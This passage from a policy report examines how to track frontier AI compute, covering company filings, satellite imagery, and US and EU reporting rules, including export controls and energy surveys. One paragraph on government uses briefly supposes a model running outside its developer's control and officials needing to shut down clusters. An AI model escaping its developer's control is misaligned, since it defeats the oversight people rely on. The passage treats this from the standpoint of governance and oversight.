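The filing also shows why a developer's capital spending can be a poor measure of its compute. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. By the end of June, it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Other companies own most of the equipment, so it appears in those companies' accounts, if they publish any.

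This will remain true of the data centres Anthropic is setting up under its Anthropic Direct programme. Forlini reports that outside partners will secure the land and power and manage the sites, while Anthropic leases the computing for five years at a total rent of $125.2 billion. The word "Direct" could mislead someone into looking for these chips among Anthropic's own assets.

#### How much computing was Anthropic using?

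Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, including $5.0 billion for short-term capacity. The other $4.9 billion, equivalent to $19.6 billion a year, would pay for roughly 2 GW at CoreWeave's $9 million to $10 million per megawatt a year.

The short-term capacity is harder to convert to gigawatts because Anthropic said it cost significantly more. It would add about 2 GW at CoreWeave's average rate, but only 0.5 GW at the $40 million per megawatt that CoreWeave said it earned on short contracts. Anthropic was therefore probably using between 2.5 and 4 GW. The true figure could be outside this range because Anthropic also uses chips designed by Google and Amazon, which may cost more or less per megawatt than Nvidia's.

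#### OpenAI

The public still learns about OpenAI's computing mainly through its suppliers. Parekh wrote in October 2026 that OpenAI's IPO was now likely to come in 2027. In June he had counted OpenAI among the companies that had filed drafts, though he described its filing as a rumour. A confidential draft would be available to the SEC's reviewers but not to the public.

A public S-1 from OpenAI could answer some questions that CoreWeave's filings leave open. Anthropic had to explain which suppliers it depended on and how firm the contracts were. The same information from OpenAI would help separate its direct purchases from capacity it gets through Microsoft, although it might not show which buildings the chips are in.

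### Satellite images and permits

Epoch AI also tracks large data centres without relying on what their owners report. For its Frontier Data Centers project, launched in November 2025, researchers combine satellite images with permits and public statements. The cooling system is often the most useful equipment to look for. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the number and size of the cooling units give an idea of how much power a building can support. Dated images also show when construction started and when the cooling equipment arrived.

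Images work whether or not a company is listed or investors care about a site. They might have shown that buildings in Denton, Texas, were behind schedule before CoreWeave told investors in November 2025 about its delays. But Epoch AI estimated that the project covered only about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity at launch. Smaller sites are easy to miss, as are clusters inside shared buildings, where the cooling equipment may serve several tenants.

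Cooling units don't show whether anyone has installed chips inside, which chips they are, or who is paying. At Ellendale, images could confirm that the AI buildings exist and help estimate their power, but the link to CoreWeave comes from the filings of the landlord, Applied Digital. The filings also show that Applied Digital runs a separate 180 MW site for cryptocurrency mining in Ellendale. Someone who had only electricity records for the total supply could mistake the mining site for frontier compute.

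Permit applications can also be incomplete. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American legal charity, published aerial photographs showing 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, though xAI had applied for a permit for only 15. The photographs were much better evidence of the site's power supply than the application. xAI was still a private company, so investors had no public accounts to check.

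A year later, SpaceX disclosed in its S-1 that Anthropic was renting part of Colossus's capacity. Someone estimating xAI's computing power from photographs of the site would naturally have credited xAI with all of it.

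## What would a compute reporting rule ask for, and which rules exist?

As of December 2026, no general rule in the United States or the European Union requires the owners of large AI clusters to tell a government which chips they have, where the chips are and who uses them. The US came closest in October 2023, when President Biden ordered owners of very large clusters to report the clusters' location and computing power. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Current rules cover narrower things, such as how much compute a developer used to train a model, how much electricity a data centre consumes, and whether a company based in China is renting American chips abroad.

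### What governments would do with the information

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for reporting. It argues that compute is easier to track than the other ingredients of an AI model. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but frontier compute consists of physical chips that very few companies can make, and a large cluster is hard to hide because it needs so much space and power.

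One use for the information is to spot a very large training run while it is still under way. Even with 100,000 H100s, a developer needs about a month to reach 10^26 FLOP. Officials who learned of the run at the start would have some time to ask about safety tests before the developer finished the model, so an early report would be much more useful than one that arrived after release.

Governments may also want to know who controls the clusters, and public sources are a poor substitute for reporting. Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues (2025) collected data on about 500 systems for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* and estimated that these made up only 10% to 20% of the world's total capacity. In their data, companies' share of computing power rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, so a government learns less and less from the machines it funds. A register updated yearly or quarterly would probably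 be enough to track who controls the clusters.

US export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but a company that can't import a chip may be able to rent one in a third country. Shipping records show where the chip went but not who uses it. To enforce the controls, officials need to know who rents the chips and which company ultimately owns the customer.

If someone stole a powerful model, or a model was running outside its developer's control, officials would need to know quickly which clusters could run it and whom to call to shut them down. A quarterly total would be almost useless for this. They would need each cluster's site and operator, and a contact who can be reached at night.

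Cloud companies could supply much of the information a reporting rule would ask for. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) suggests that compute providers could keep records for governments, verify what customers tell regulators, secure the models on their systems and help enforce the rules. Providers already know how many chips each customer uses and for how long, because they bill for it. They may also be able to distinguish training from inference by patterns of activity, without reading the customer's data.

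The main weakness of relying on cloud companies is that each one sees only the computing it provides. A customer could split a training run between CoreWeave and Nebius, or do some of it on its own chips. Providers also can't always tell who is using their computing when a customer resells it, as Microsoft may do with CoreWeave's.

### Cost, secrecy and security

Cost is the weakest objection to a reporting rule with a high threshold. When the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports in 2024, it estimated that at most 15 companies would exceed its thresholds and that reporting would take them about 5,000 hours a year in total. That is a trivial burden for companies that spend billions of dollars on chips.

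Some other proposals would be much more burdensome. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) proposes that countries monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which is two ordinary servers. Many universities and small companies would have to register. The aim is to stop anyone from secretly training a dangerous model, which a threshold of 100,000 chips would not do.

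Companies have better grounds to worry about secrecy. A chip count would help competitors work out CoreWeave's prices, and a customer list would reveal which developers were expanding. Reporting confidentially to a government avoids most of this but creates a security problem, because a single database of the world's largest clusters, their contents and their users would be very attractive to spies and saboteurs. Sastry and colleagues also worry that governments could gain too much power over AI by controlling compute. They recommend exempting small-scale computing and reviewing the rules regularly.

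A reasonable compromise would be to publish totals and keep site-level details confidential. Locations are probably the least sensitive detail, since landlords' filings and satellite images already reveal many of them.

The most serious objection is that a rule could measure the wrong thing. As algorithms improve, developers can train an equally capable model with less compute, so a fixed FLOP threshold catches fewer of the models that matter. Ord (2025) adds in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that developers can make a model more capable by letting it use more compute when it answers, which doesn't count towards a training threshold.

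One reason to require reports on clusters as well as training runs is that developers can use the same chips for training or inference, so a cluster report stays useful when they shift chips between the two. But cluster thresholds also need updating, because faster chips let a smaller cluster reach the same total computing power.

### The rules and proposals so far

The table converts each hardware threshold into H100s, at about 10^15 FLOP per second and 1.5 kW each.

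| Rule or proposal | Who has to report or comply | Threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Model developers; cluster owners | 10^26 FLOP for models; 10^20 FLOP per second for clusters (100,000 H100s) | Revoked January 2025 |
| US proposal on foreign cloud customers (January 2024) | US cloud providers | Any foreign customer; extra reports for large AI training | Apparently never finalised |
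| US proposal on quarterly reports (September 2024) | Model developers; cluster owners | As in the executive order | Never finalised |
| EU AI Act | Model developers | 10^25 FLOP | In force |
| EU data centre energy reporting | Data centre owners and operators | 500 kW (330 H100s) | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Model developers | 10^26 FLOP | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Model developers | 10^26 FLOP | Takes effect January 2027 |
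| US remote-access rule | Chip exporters; overseas data centres | 12 million TPP (750 H100s) for Chinese and certain other customers | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| US data centre energy survey | Data centres | 1 MW (670 H100s) | Proposed |
| White House accord | Six AI companies | None | Voluntary |

#### The US order of 2023

Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president demand information from industry, to require two kinds of reports. A company training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, or planning to, had to report on the training, its security measures, who held the finished model and the results of safety tests. The threshold was 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

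A cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre, had network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 FLOP per second. Such a cluster could reach the threshold for models, 10^26 FLOP, in about a month.

But the rule would probably have missed most or all of CoreWeave's GPUs. At the end of 2024 the company had 250,000 of them, with a combined peak of roughly 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP per second, well above the threshold. They were spread over 32 sites, though, and the 42,000 H200s in the cluster that State of AI lists had a combined peak of only 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP per second. CoreWeave could have had enough chips to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in a month without having any cluster it had to report.

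Newer chips would have changed this. A 100 MW building, such as the first one CoreWeave leased at Ellendale, could power about 48,000 GB200s, with a combined peak of 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

The order also didn't require cluster owners to name their customers. A separate Commerce Department proposal in January 2024 would have required US cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, including those who came through foreign resellers. Providers would also have had to report when a foreign customer's purchase could let it train a large model that could be used for malicious hacking. The proposal would not have covered American customers such as Microsoft.

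In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the order's reporting duties permanent. Every quarter, companies would have had to report training runs and clusters above the thresholds, including any planned for the next six months, and answer the department's questions within 30 days. This would have given officials advance notice of particular training runs, which listed companies' filings rarely provide.

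Commerce had not finalised either proposal when Trump returned to office. He revoked Biden's order on his first day, as the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported. The cloud proposal's identification part also rested on an order Trump had signed in January 2021, so Commerce could have continued with it.

#### The EU's two separate systems

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission tells developers to estimate training compute before a large training run begins, so the notice can come before the model exists. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

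Developers must also keep technical documentation for regulators, including how much compute and energy training used and how long it took. This is the strongest reporting duty on large training runs now in force. It applies to whoever develops the model, so CoreWeave has no obligations to the Commission under this part of the Act if it only rents out the chips.

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive puts a different duty on the owners and operators of data centres. If a data centre has at least 500 kW of computing equipment, they must report its owner, operator, location, power and energy use each year. The first reports were due in September 2024. The threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI cluster, and the rule should apply to CoreWeave's planned capacity in Spain once it opens.

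These energy reports go into a European database, but the Commission publishes only totals and keeps the figures for individual sites confidential. The reports also don't identify the AI developers using the chips. The Commission could learn from another reporting system that a developer had trained a large model, and from the energy reports that a data centre used 100 MW, and still not know whether the model was trained there.

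#### California and New York

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required anyone operating a cluster of at least 10^20 FLOP per second to check the identity of customers buying enough computing to train a very large model. Operators would also have had to assess whether those customers planned to train one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

The law he signed a year later, SB 53, dropped the duties on cluster operators. Since January 2026 it has applied to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, though most of its duties fall only on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a safety framework and send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. All developers covered by the law must report serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days.

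New York's RAISE Act is similar, though it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Coverage under both laws depends on training compute, so a developer has to work out its FLOP total to know whether it is covered. Neither law requires developers to report which clusters they used or who owned them.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The newest US rule comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the bureau had held since 2009 that selling computing capacity over the internet was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it was not allowed to buy.

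In January 2026 the US government relaxed its controls on selling certain chips to China, on conditions listed in the Federal Register (2026). The recipient had to screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote access, and a third-party laboratory had to test every shipment. In May, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they already needed a licence to supply a company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. Neither measure addressed a Malaysian data centre that bought the chips for itself and rented them out.

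BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes much of this gap. Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre providing a "significant volume" of computing to a company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places. A data centre that already has the chips may need a licence too if it later takes on such a customer.

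"Significant" means more than 12 million in total processing performance (TPP), a measure used in export controls:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 16,000. The threshold therefore equals about 750 H100s, or 300 GB200s. At 40% utilization, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to train a model with 10^26 FLOP, but they could easily run a finished model for many users. BIS says it wants to restrict both training and running models.

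The threshold is also harder to avoid than Biden's. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold counts computing across "linked data centres", meaning sites that share resources over a network and work as a unit. Splitting a cluster between two connected buildings would not get a customer below the limit.

The rule will give the US government new information about users. Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate who owns their customers. Data centres that were already serving companies covered by the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. BIS should learn from their applications about arrangements it may not have known of.

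Some companies that don't need a licence must still report. The rule adds a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Exporters can use its exclusion for US-based companies only if they report to BIS. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026) notes that a separate exception, for computing used only to recommend products or posts, also requires reporting.

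This could affect CoreWeave, which has contracted for power in Indonesia. As a US company, it should qualify for the exclusion. The exporter would then have to report the shipments to BIS, which could learn about CoreWeave's chips in Indonesia before CoreWeave's investors do.

The rule is still far from a register of frontier compute. Its new licence requirement for data centres targets what BIS calls "data centers in third countries", while most of CoreWeave's capacity is in the United States. A US developer that rents 100,000 GPUs in Texas doesn't have to report anything to BIS under that requirement. Companies must also check a customer's ownership, but they mostly keep those records themselves unless someone applies for a licence or BIS investigates.

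The same rule formally ended BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the Biden administration issued a week before it left office and which would have extended chip licensing to most of the world. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes a required certification to Commerce before shipments above 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. The framework, which the Trump administration never enforced, would also have tracked exports rather than clusters inside the US.

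### Electricity surveys and voluntary promises

US energy agencies may soon know more about data centres than the agencies responsible for AI do. On 27 November 2026 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics office, proposed an annual survey of every data centre designed for 1 MW or more. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) puts the number of filers at about 1,400. The survey would replace estimates of electricity use with figures for individual facilities.

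The first survey would take place in 2027, according to the Chinese-language news report *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (商傳媒, 2026). It would count a campus whose buildings share power and cooling as one facility, so the results might not show each building's capacity. The public can comment until 26 January 2027, and the details may change.

商傳媒 also reports that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has approved a proposal for a register of large loads, in which utilities would list customers that use 50 MW or more. That is enough power for about 24,000 GB200s. 商傳媒 adds that on 1 December Congress passed a bill that would have the EIA collect data on computing sites through an existing form for utilities.

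A utility's register would be a useful independent check, because the utility has no reason to exaggerate a cloud company's size. But it would not identify the chips or even show that a site runs AI. At Ellendale, for example, both the bitcoin mine and the AI buildings would qualify for the register.

The White House has preferred voluntary agreements for AI itself. On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. They agreed to monitor their models for dangerous capabilities, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee the work (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026) sums up part of its message as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of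 accelerating ambition*.

The accord's four layers of controls don't include compute reporting. None of the neoclouds, including CoreWeave, signed it, and neither did Microsoft or Amazon, so much of the industry's capacity belongs to companies outside the agreement. An auditor might examine a developer's clusters while checking its security, but the accord doesn't guarantee that the government would receive the results.

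A separate federal framework for reviewing frontier models supports Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026. It is voluntary and was still confidential in September. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it. The framework could include questions about compute, but outsiders can't check. Because it is voluntary, the government can't use it to learn about a cluster whose owner doesn't take part.

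### What a complete rule would need

Existing rules cover chips and users least. European regulators can learn a data centre's owner, location and power, and BIS will learn about some chips and customers abroad. But no US or EU rule requires the owner of a large cluster to report all of this, and none covers an ordinary American cluster with an American customer.

The company that owns the GPUs should probably file the main report, since a register based on owners would count each chip once. The report would have to cover linked sites, or companies could stay below the threshold by splitting their chips among several sites. Owners often don't know the end user, so any customer that resells the computing would need to report who uses it. Developers would report their own training runs, because only they can add up the compute they used at several providers.

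Verifying the reports is the hardest part. A government could fairly soon compare them with chip sales, electricity records and satellite images, but checking what the chips are doing is more difficult. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues (2025) propose security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them and protection for whistleblowers, but they warn that much of the technology does not exist yet or has not been seriously tested.

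The checklist below sets out what a full rule would ask for and the closest duty that already exists.

| Field | What the report would contain | Closest duty in force |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The company that owns the GPUs, and its ultimate parent | EU energy reporting names the data centre's owner, who may not own the GPUs |
| Operator | The company that runs the cluster, with an emergency contact | EU energy reporting names the data centre's operator |
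| Location | The address of each building and any linked sites | EU energy reporting, with site details confidential |
| Chip type and number | Each model of chip, with separate counts for installed and working chips | None in general; US exporters report some shipments to five countries |
| Power | Megawatts available to computing equipment, without cooling | EU energy reporting |
| Customer | Who signed the contract, its ultimate parent, and how many chips it reserved | None in general; overseas data centres must check for owners in China and certain other countries |
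| End user | The organisation whose models run on the chips, including through resellers | None in general; the US remote-access rule covers some indirect users |
| Large training runs | Planned and actual FLOP, dates, and the clusters involved | EU AI Act, for the developer's total above 10^25 FLOP |
| Timing | Notice before a large cluster or training run starts, then quarterly updates | EU AI Act, within two weeks of reaching the threshold or expecting to |
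| Verification | Purchase and electricity records, with a right for officials to inspect | None designed for clusters |

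## How much of that can investor disclosure supply?

CoreWeave's filings fully supply one of the ten fields on the checklist, partly supply eight, and contain nothing on the tenth, large training runs. They show fairly well who owns the equipment, how much power it has and who pays for it, but much less about where the chips are and who uses them. CoreWeave is publicly listed and does little except rent out GPUs, so most other companies would score lower.

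The table assumes a rule would require data on each cluster, so a company-wide total counts as "partly". Some of the evidence comes from CoreWeave's (2026) 10-Q for the first quarter of 2026.

| Field | Score | Evidence from CoreWeave |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Supplied | Subsidiaries own the GPUs behind its secured loans, and CoreWeave, Inc. is their parent |
| Operator | Partly | CoreWeave runs the clusters, but the contact number on its 10-K is for head office |
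| Location | Partly | The 10-Q places its leased data centres in the United States, Europe and the United Kingdom |
| Chip type and number | Partly | More than 250,000 GPUs at the end of 2024, with no split by model |
| Power | Partly | More than 1.7 GW active in September 2026, as a single total |
| Customer | Partly | Microsoft supplied 67% of revenue in 2025, but the number of chips it reserved is unknown |
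| End user | Partly | One loan agreement names OpenAI, but nothing shows who used the capacity Microsoft paid for |
| Large training runs | Not at all | The one training job in the prospectus is an eleven-minute benchmark test |
| Timing | Partly | Results come out quarterly, with no notice before a cluster or training run starts |
| Verification | Partly | An auditor examined the 2025 accounts, but not the 850 MW of active power |

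Some of the partial scores are much better than others. The power data is nearly complete, since CoreWeave updates its total every quarter. In June 2026 it had 51 data centres with more than 1.5 GW in total, or about 30 MW each on average. A register would mainly need that total split by site. Investor disclosures include information about end users mostly by chance.

CoreWeave discloses only some information about its customers. In the first quarter of 2026, two customers together supplied about 65% of its revenue. A year earlier, one customer had supplied 72% and no other had reached 10%. CoreWeave clearly had a second large customer by 2026, but its discussion of customer concentration risk doesn't include either customer's name or separate share.

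### The case for relying on filings

The main advantage of filings is that they already exist. CoreWeave's have continued under a law Congress passed in the 1930s, while Biden's reporting order lasted less than 15 months. Governments can also read the filings without permission.

Filings are also public, so people outside government can find mistakes and make connections. Cape Fear Advisors was able to match Anthropic's spending on short-term computing to SpaceX's unnamed customer because each company had published its side of the deal. If they had reported in confidence to different agencies, perhaps nobody would have compared the figures.

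Companies face penalties for giving investors wrong figures. An auditor examines the annual accounts, shareholders can sue over false statements, and lenders with billions of dollars at stake have reason to check the figures themselves. A new compute register would take years to develop similar safeguards.

Companies must also disclose important facts that no official thought to ask about. CoreWeave told investors that Nvidia had agreed to pay for capacity CoreWeave couldn't sell to others. This matters to anyone judging how strong the demand for chips is, but a form covering only chips, sites and users would not have included it.

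### What filings miss

A training run that is large by legal standards can be a tiny item in a company's accounts. Reaching 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40% utilization. At the estimated 2024 price of $2.14 an hour, renting the chips would cost about $150 million. A CoreWeave customer could have paid for three such runs in 2025 and stayed below the 10% threshold. For a hyperscaler with $200 billion in revenue, $150 million is less than 0.1% of the total.

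The largest clusters are now too expensive for anyone to leave out of investor disclosures. A 1 GW site needs roughly $40 billion, going by what IREN agreed to pay for equipment and what Applied Digital borrowed for a building, and that amount would matter to investors in any company. But a cluster of 32,000 H100s, which could reach 10^26 FLOP in about three months, would cost only around $1.4 billion, which a hyperscaler could easily treat as routine and not disclose.

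#### Private companies and hidden terms

Private companies don't have to file, but frontier compute has become so expensive that many of its owners and users end up raising money from the public, as SpaceX and Anthropic did in 2026. Listed companies also disclose some of their deals with private ones, which is how outsiders know most of what they know about OpenAI's contracts.

Investor disclosure works for companies that are not trying to hide. A company that wanted to keep a cluster secret could stay private, raise money from a few large investors and rent from a private landlord. Investor disclosure also doesn't cover governments' own clusters. A reporting rule is most useful for these cases.

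Listed companies can also hide a lot. CoreWeave redacted the customers' names in two of its loan agreements. Journalists or the other party sometimes reveal such details, as Bloomberg did by naming Meta, but nobody can count on it. Investors often don't need the name if they know the customer's credit rating, but anyone trying to find out which developer controls the chips does.

#### Late on use, early on construction

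CoreWeave released its third-quarter results on 10 November 2026, 41 days after the quarter ended (Wheatley, 2026, *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*). A developer with 100,000 H100s could have started a 10^26 FLOP training run on 1 July and finished it by the end of July, more than three months before the results came out.

Filings reveal much more about construction. CoreWeave's first OpenAI contract and Applied Digital's Ellendale leases both became public months before the capacity opened. A government could use such documents to learn where large clusters are likely to appear, but not whether a training run had begun.

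#### The incentive to sound optimistic

Executives who own shares gain when investors expect fast growth, and the amounts can be large. According to the 10-K, three of CoreWeave's co-founders adopted plans in November 2025 to sell up to about 20 million shares during 2026, including shares held by relatives and trusts, but only above certain prices. Such plans are common, and executives fix the terms in advance so that they can't trade on inside information later. At the closing price on 16 December 2025, 20 million shares would have been worth about $1.4 billion.

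Forecasts deserve the most suspicion, and forecasts of equipment spending may be less reliable than forecasts of revenue. In November 2025, CoreWeave cut its August forecast for capital spending by 40% but lowered the midpoint of its revenue forecast by only 3%, according to figures from Fortune.

This bias at least has a known direction, since a company has reason to exaggerate its capacity to investors and to understate it to a regulator that imposes duties above a capacity threshold. A regulator with both figures could treat a large gap between them as grounds for an inspection.

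#### What the chips are for

Securities law offers no good way to learn how customers use the chips. Investors care whether a customer pays, and under a take-or-pay contract, payment doesn't depend on what the customer does with the chips. Defenders of filings can say at most that other laws, such as the EU AI Act, could cover use, and that filings could supply some of the missing information about hardware.

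### Weak controls and the limits of an audit

The "material weaknesses" that CoreWeave reported before its IPO were still there at the end of 2025. In its 10-K, CoreWeave describes three problems:

- It lacked effective controls over the software behind its accounts, including who could access or change it.
- It didn't separate duties enough. Companies do this so that, for example, one person can't both enter a payment and approve it.
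- It had too few qualified people in accounting, finance and operations.

CoreWeave says none of this caused a material error in its accounts. It has hired more staff and outside consultants, but its 10-Q for the first quarter of 2026 still listed the weaknesses as needing to be fixed. The 10-K contains no formal assessment of the controls by management or the auditor, because the SEC gives newly listed companies extra time to provide one.

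These problems with financial record-keeping are a reason for caution, since a company that struggles to keep reliable accounts may also struggle to keep a reliable inventory, but they don't show that CoreWeave miscounts its chips. The law sets a standard for financial controls that a company can fail, but none for counting GPUs or measuring active power.

The auditor's opinion covers the financial statements and their notes. Accounting rules require companies to disclose remaining performance obligations in the notes, so the opinion covers the $60.7 billion that CoreWeave reported for the end of 2025. It doesn't cover the other $6.1 billion in revenue backlog, the 43 data centres or the 3.1 GW of contracted power. Auditors have to read the rest of an annual report for conflicts with the financial statements, but they don't have to measure the power at each site. They only review quarterly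 financial statements, which involves much less testing than an audit.

Auditors gather evidence that a company's equipment exists, but they are looking for errors large enough to matter to investors. One common rule of thumb sets that threshold at 0.5% to 1% of revenue. For CoreWeave in 2025, this would be about $26 million to $51 million, or roughly 570 to 1,140 GPUs at $45,000 each. The new US rule on remote access starts at about 750 H100s, so an auditor could reasonably accept an error as large as a cluster that export officials want to know about.

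### Will the filings stay this detailed?

The SEC is moving towards requiring less disclosure. On 5 May 2026 it proposed letting companies report twice a year instead of every quarter. Cohen, Downes and colleagues (2026) explain in *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting* that a company that chose this would replace its three 10-Qs with one six-month report on a new Form 10-S. It would make the choice by ticking a box on its 10-K and could not change it until the next 10-K. Companies that did nothing would stay on quarterly reporting, which the SEC has required since 1970.

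The SEC does not appear to have adopted the proposal by early December 2026. It was still under debate on 24 November, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) reported that a group of Wharton professors think the SEC overstates the proposal's benefits and understates its harms.

Of more than 170,000 original comment letters sent by 8 August, 99.5% opposed the change. The count is by Tzachi Zach, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, and is cited in MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*. Almazora (2026), in *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*, reports that professional bodies also opposed it, including the CFA Institute, which warned of wider information gaps and higher costs. But the SEC doesn't have to follow the majority, and President Trump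 himself called for the change in September 2025.

SEC chairman Paul Atkins argues that more flexible reporting would encourage companies to go public and stay public. If he is right, the change could even help people who track compute, because two reports a year from a company like Lambda would be far better than none. But SpaceX and Anthropic both listed under the existing rules, which is some reason to doubt him. Their need for money probably influenced them much more than the cost of two extra reports.

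CoreWeave might not change much. Cohen and colleagues expect many companies that switch to keep announcing quarterly results, partly because lenders often require quarterly figures anyway. They think smaller companies are more likely to stop. CoreWeave borrows so often that stopping would probably be expensive.

However, a results announcement usually has less detail than a 10-Q, and the company chooses what to include. A company that switched could go more than six months without filing full accounts, from its half-year report in August to its 10-K around the end of February. CoreWeave added about $12.1 billion of debt in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and the notes to a 10-Q are where a reader would normally look for the terms. (Nebius would be unaffected, since the proposal leaves the rules for foreign private issuers as they are.)

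#### A delay in checking controls

Another SEC proposal from May 2026 could matter more for CoreWeave. Under current rules, CoreWeave should become a "large accelerated filer" at the end of 2026, and its auditor would then have to report on its financial controls in the next 10-K. According to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Streamlined Filer Status Categories*, the proposal would require five years of reporting, instead of one, before a company could enter that category. CoreWeave listed in March 2025, so if the new test applied to it, the auditor's first report might not come until the 10-K for 2030.

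Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework* gives the SEC's estimate that 80.8% of companies filing on US forms would be exempt from this audit of controls. These companies account for only 6.5% of the value of shares in public hands, but the five-year wait would apply to new companies of any size, including SpaceX and Anthropic, which listed after the SEC made its estimate. Much of the new information about frontier compute comes from companies like these.

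### Could securities rules cover compute?

The SEC could in principle require listed companies to report chips, sites and power. Two earlier attempts to use investor disclosure for wider purposes went badly in different ways. Oil reserve reporting, a third precedent, has worked much better and would be a good model for compute.

#### Conflict minerals

In 2010 Congress told the SEC to make companies investigate whether any tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold in their products came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) or its neighbours, where armed groups profit from mining. Companies have filed reports on these minerals since 2014.

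Many companies still can't trace their minerals. The US Government Accountability Office's *Conflict Minerals* estimates that 63% of the companies that filed in 2023 reached a preliminary conclusion about where their minerals came from. Of those that then investigated further, 62% could not determine the source. The previous year's edition put the two figures at 51% and 53%. That edition's margin of error was up to 10 percentage points, so it isn't clear that tracing got harder.

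The number of companies filing conflict-mineral reports fell from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005 in 2022, according to *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says*. According to the same article, a company that finds its purchases supported armed groups only has to report this and faces no sanction.

Tracing compute should be easier than tracing minerals. A manufacturer may be many steps away from the mine, and smugglers work to hide where gold came from. CoreWeave sells directly to its customers, so it would have to rely on someone else to identify the user only when a customer such as Microsoft resells the capacity. But if the law put a duty only on the cloud company, reports about end users could easily fill up with "unable to determine", as the mineral reports have.

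The rule also failed to achieve its larger aim. GAO found that it has not reduced violence in the DRC, according to a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. This is a reason not to expect publicity alone to change what companies or armed groups do. That matters less for a compute rule meant to inform officials, as long as they have the power to act on what they learn.

#### The ruling on compelled speech

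Business groups challenged the minerals rule in court and won on one point. In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*, a federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the government could not force a company to state that its products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The court upheld that decision 2–1 in August 2015. The majority thought the phrase violated companies' First Amendment right to free speech by making them condemn their own products. The court left in place the basic duties to investigate and file a report.

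US courts give the government more freedom to require purely factual and uncontroversial statements than to require opinions. A rule that asked for the number of H100s at an address would be much easier to defend than one that made a company describe its cluster as dangerous. But the 2015 majority said this extra freedom applies mainly to advertising and product labels, and a securities filing is neither. A chip-count requirement would probably survive a challenge, but a company would have an argument against it.

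Confidential reports to an agency carry less of this risk. The judges in the minerals case were concerned about companies having to criticise themselves in public, including on their own websites.

#### The climate rule

The SEC adopted its climate disclosure rule in March 2024. The rule would have required listed companies to describe the climate risks they faced, and many larger ones to report their greenhouse gas emissions if material. The SEC had already dropped its most ambitious idea, requiring companies to report emissions from their suppliers and customers.

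States and business groups sued immediately, and the SEC paused the rule within a month. In March 2025, under new leadership, the SEC stopped defending the rule in court, and companies have never had to comply with it.

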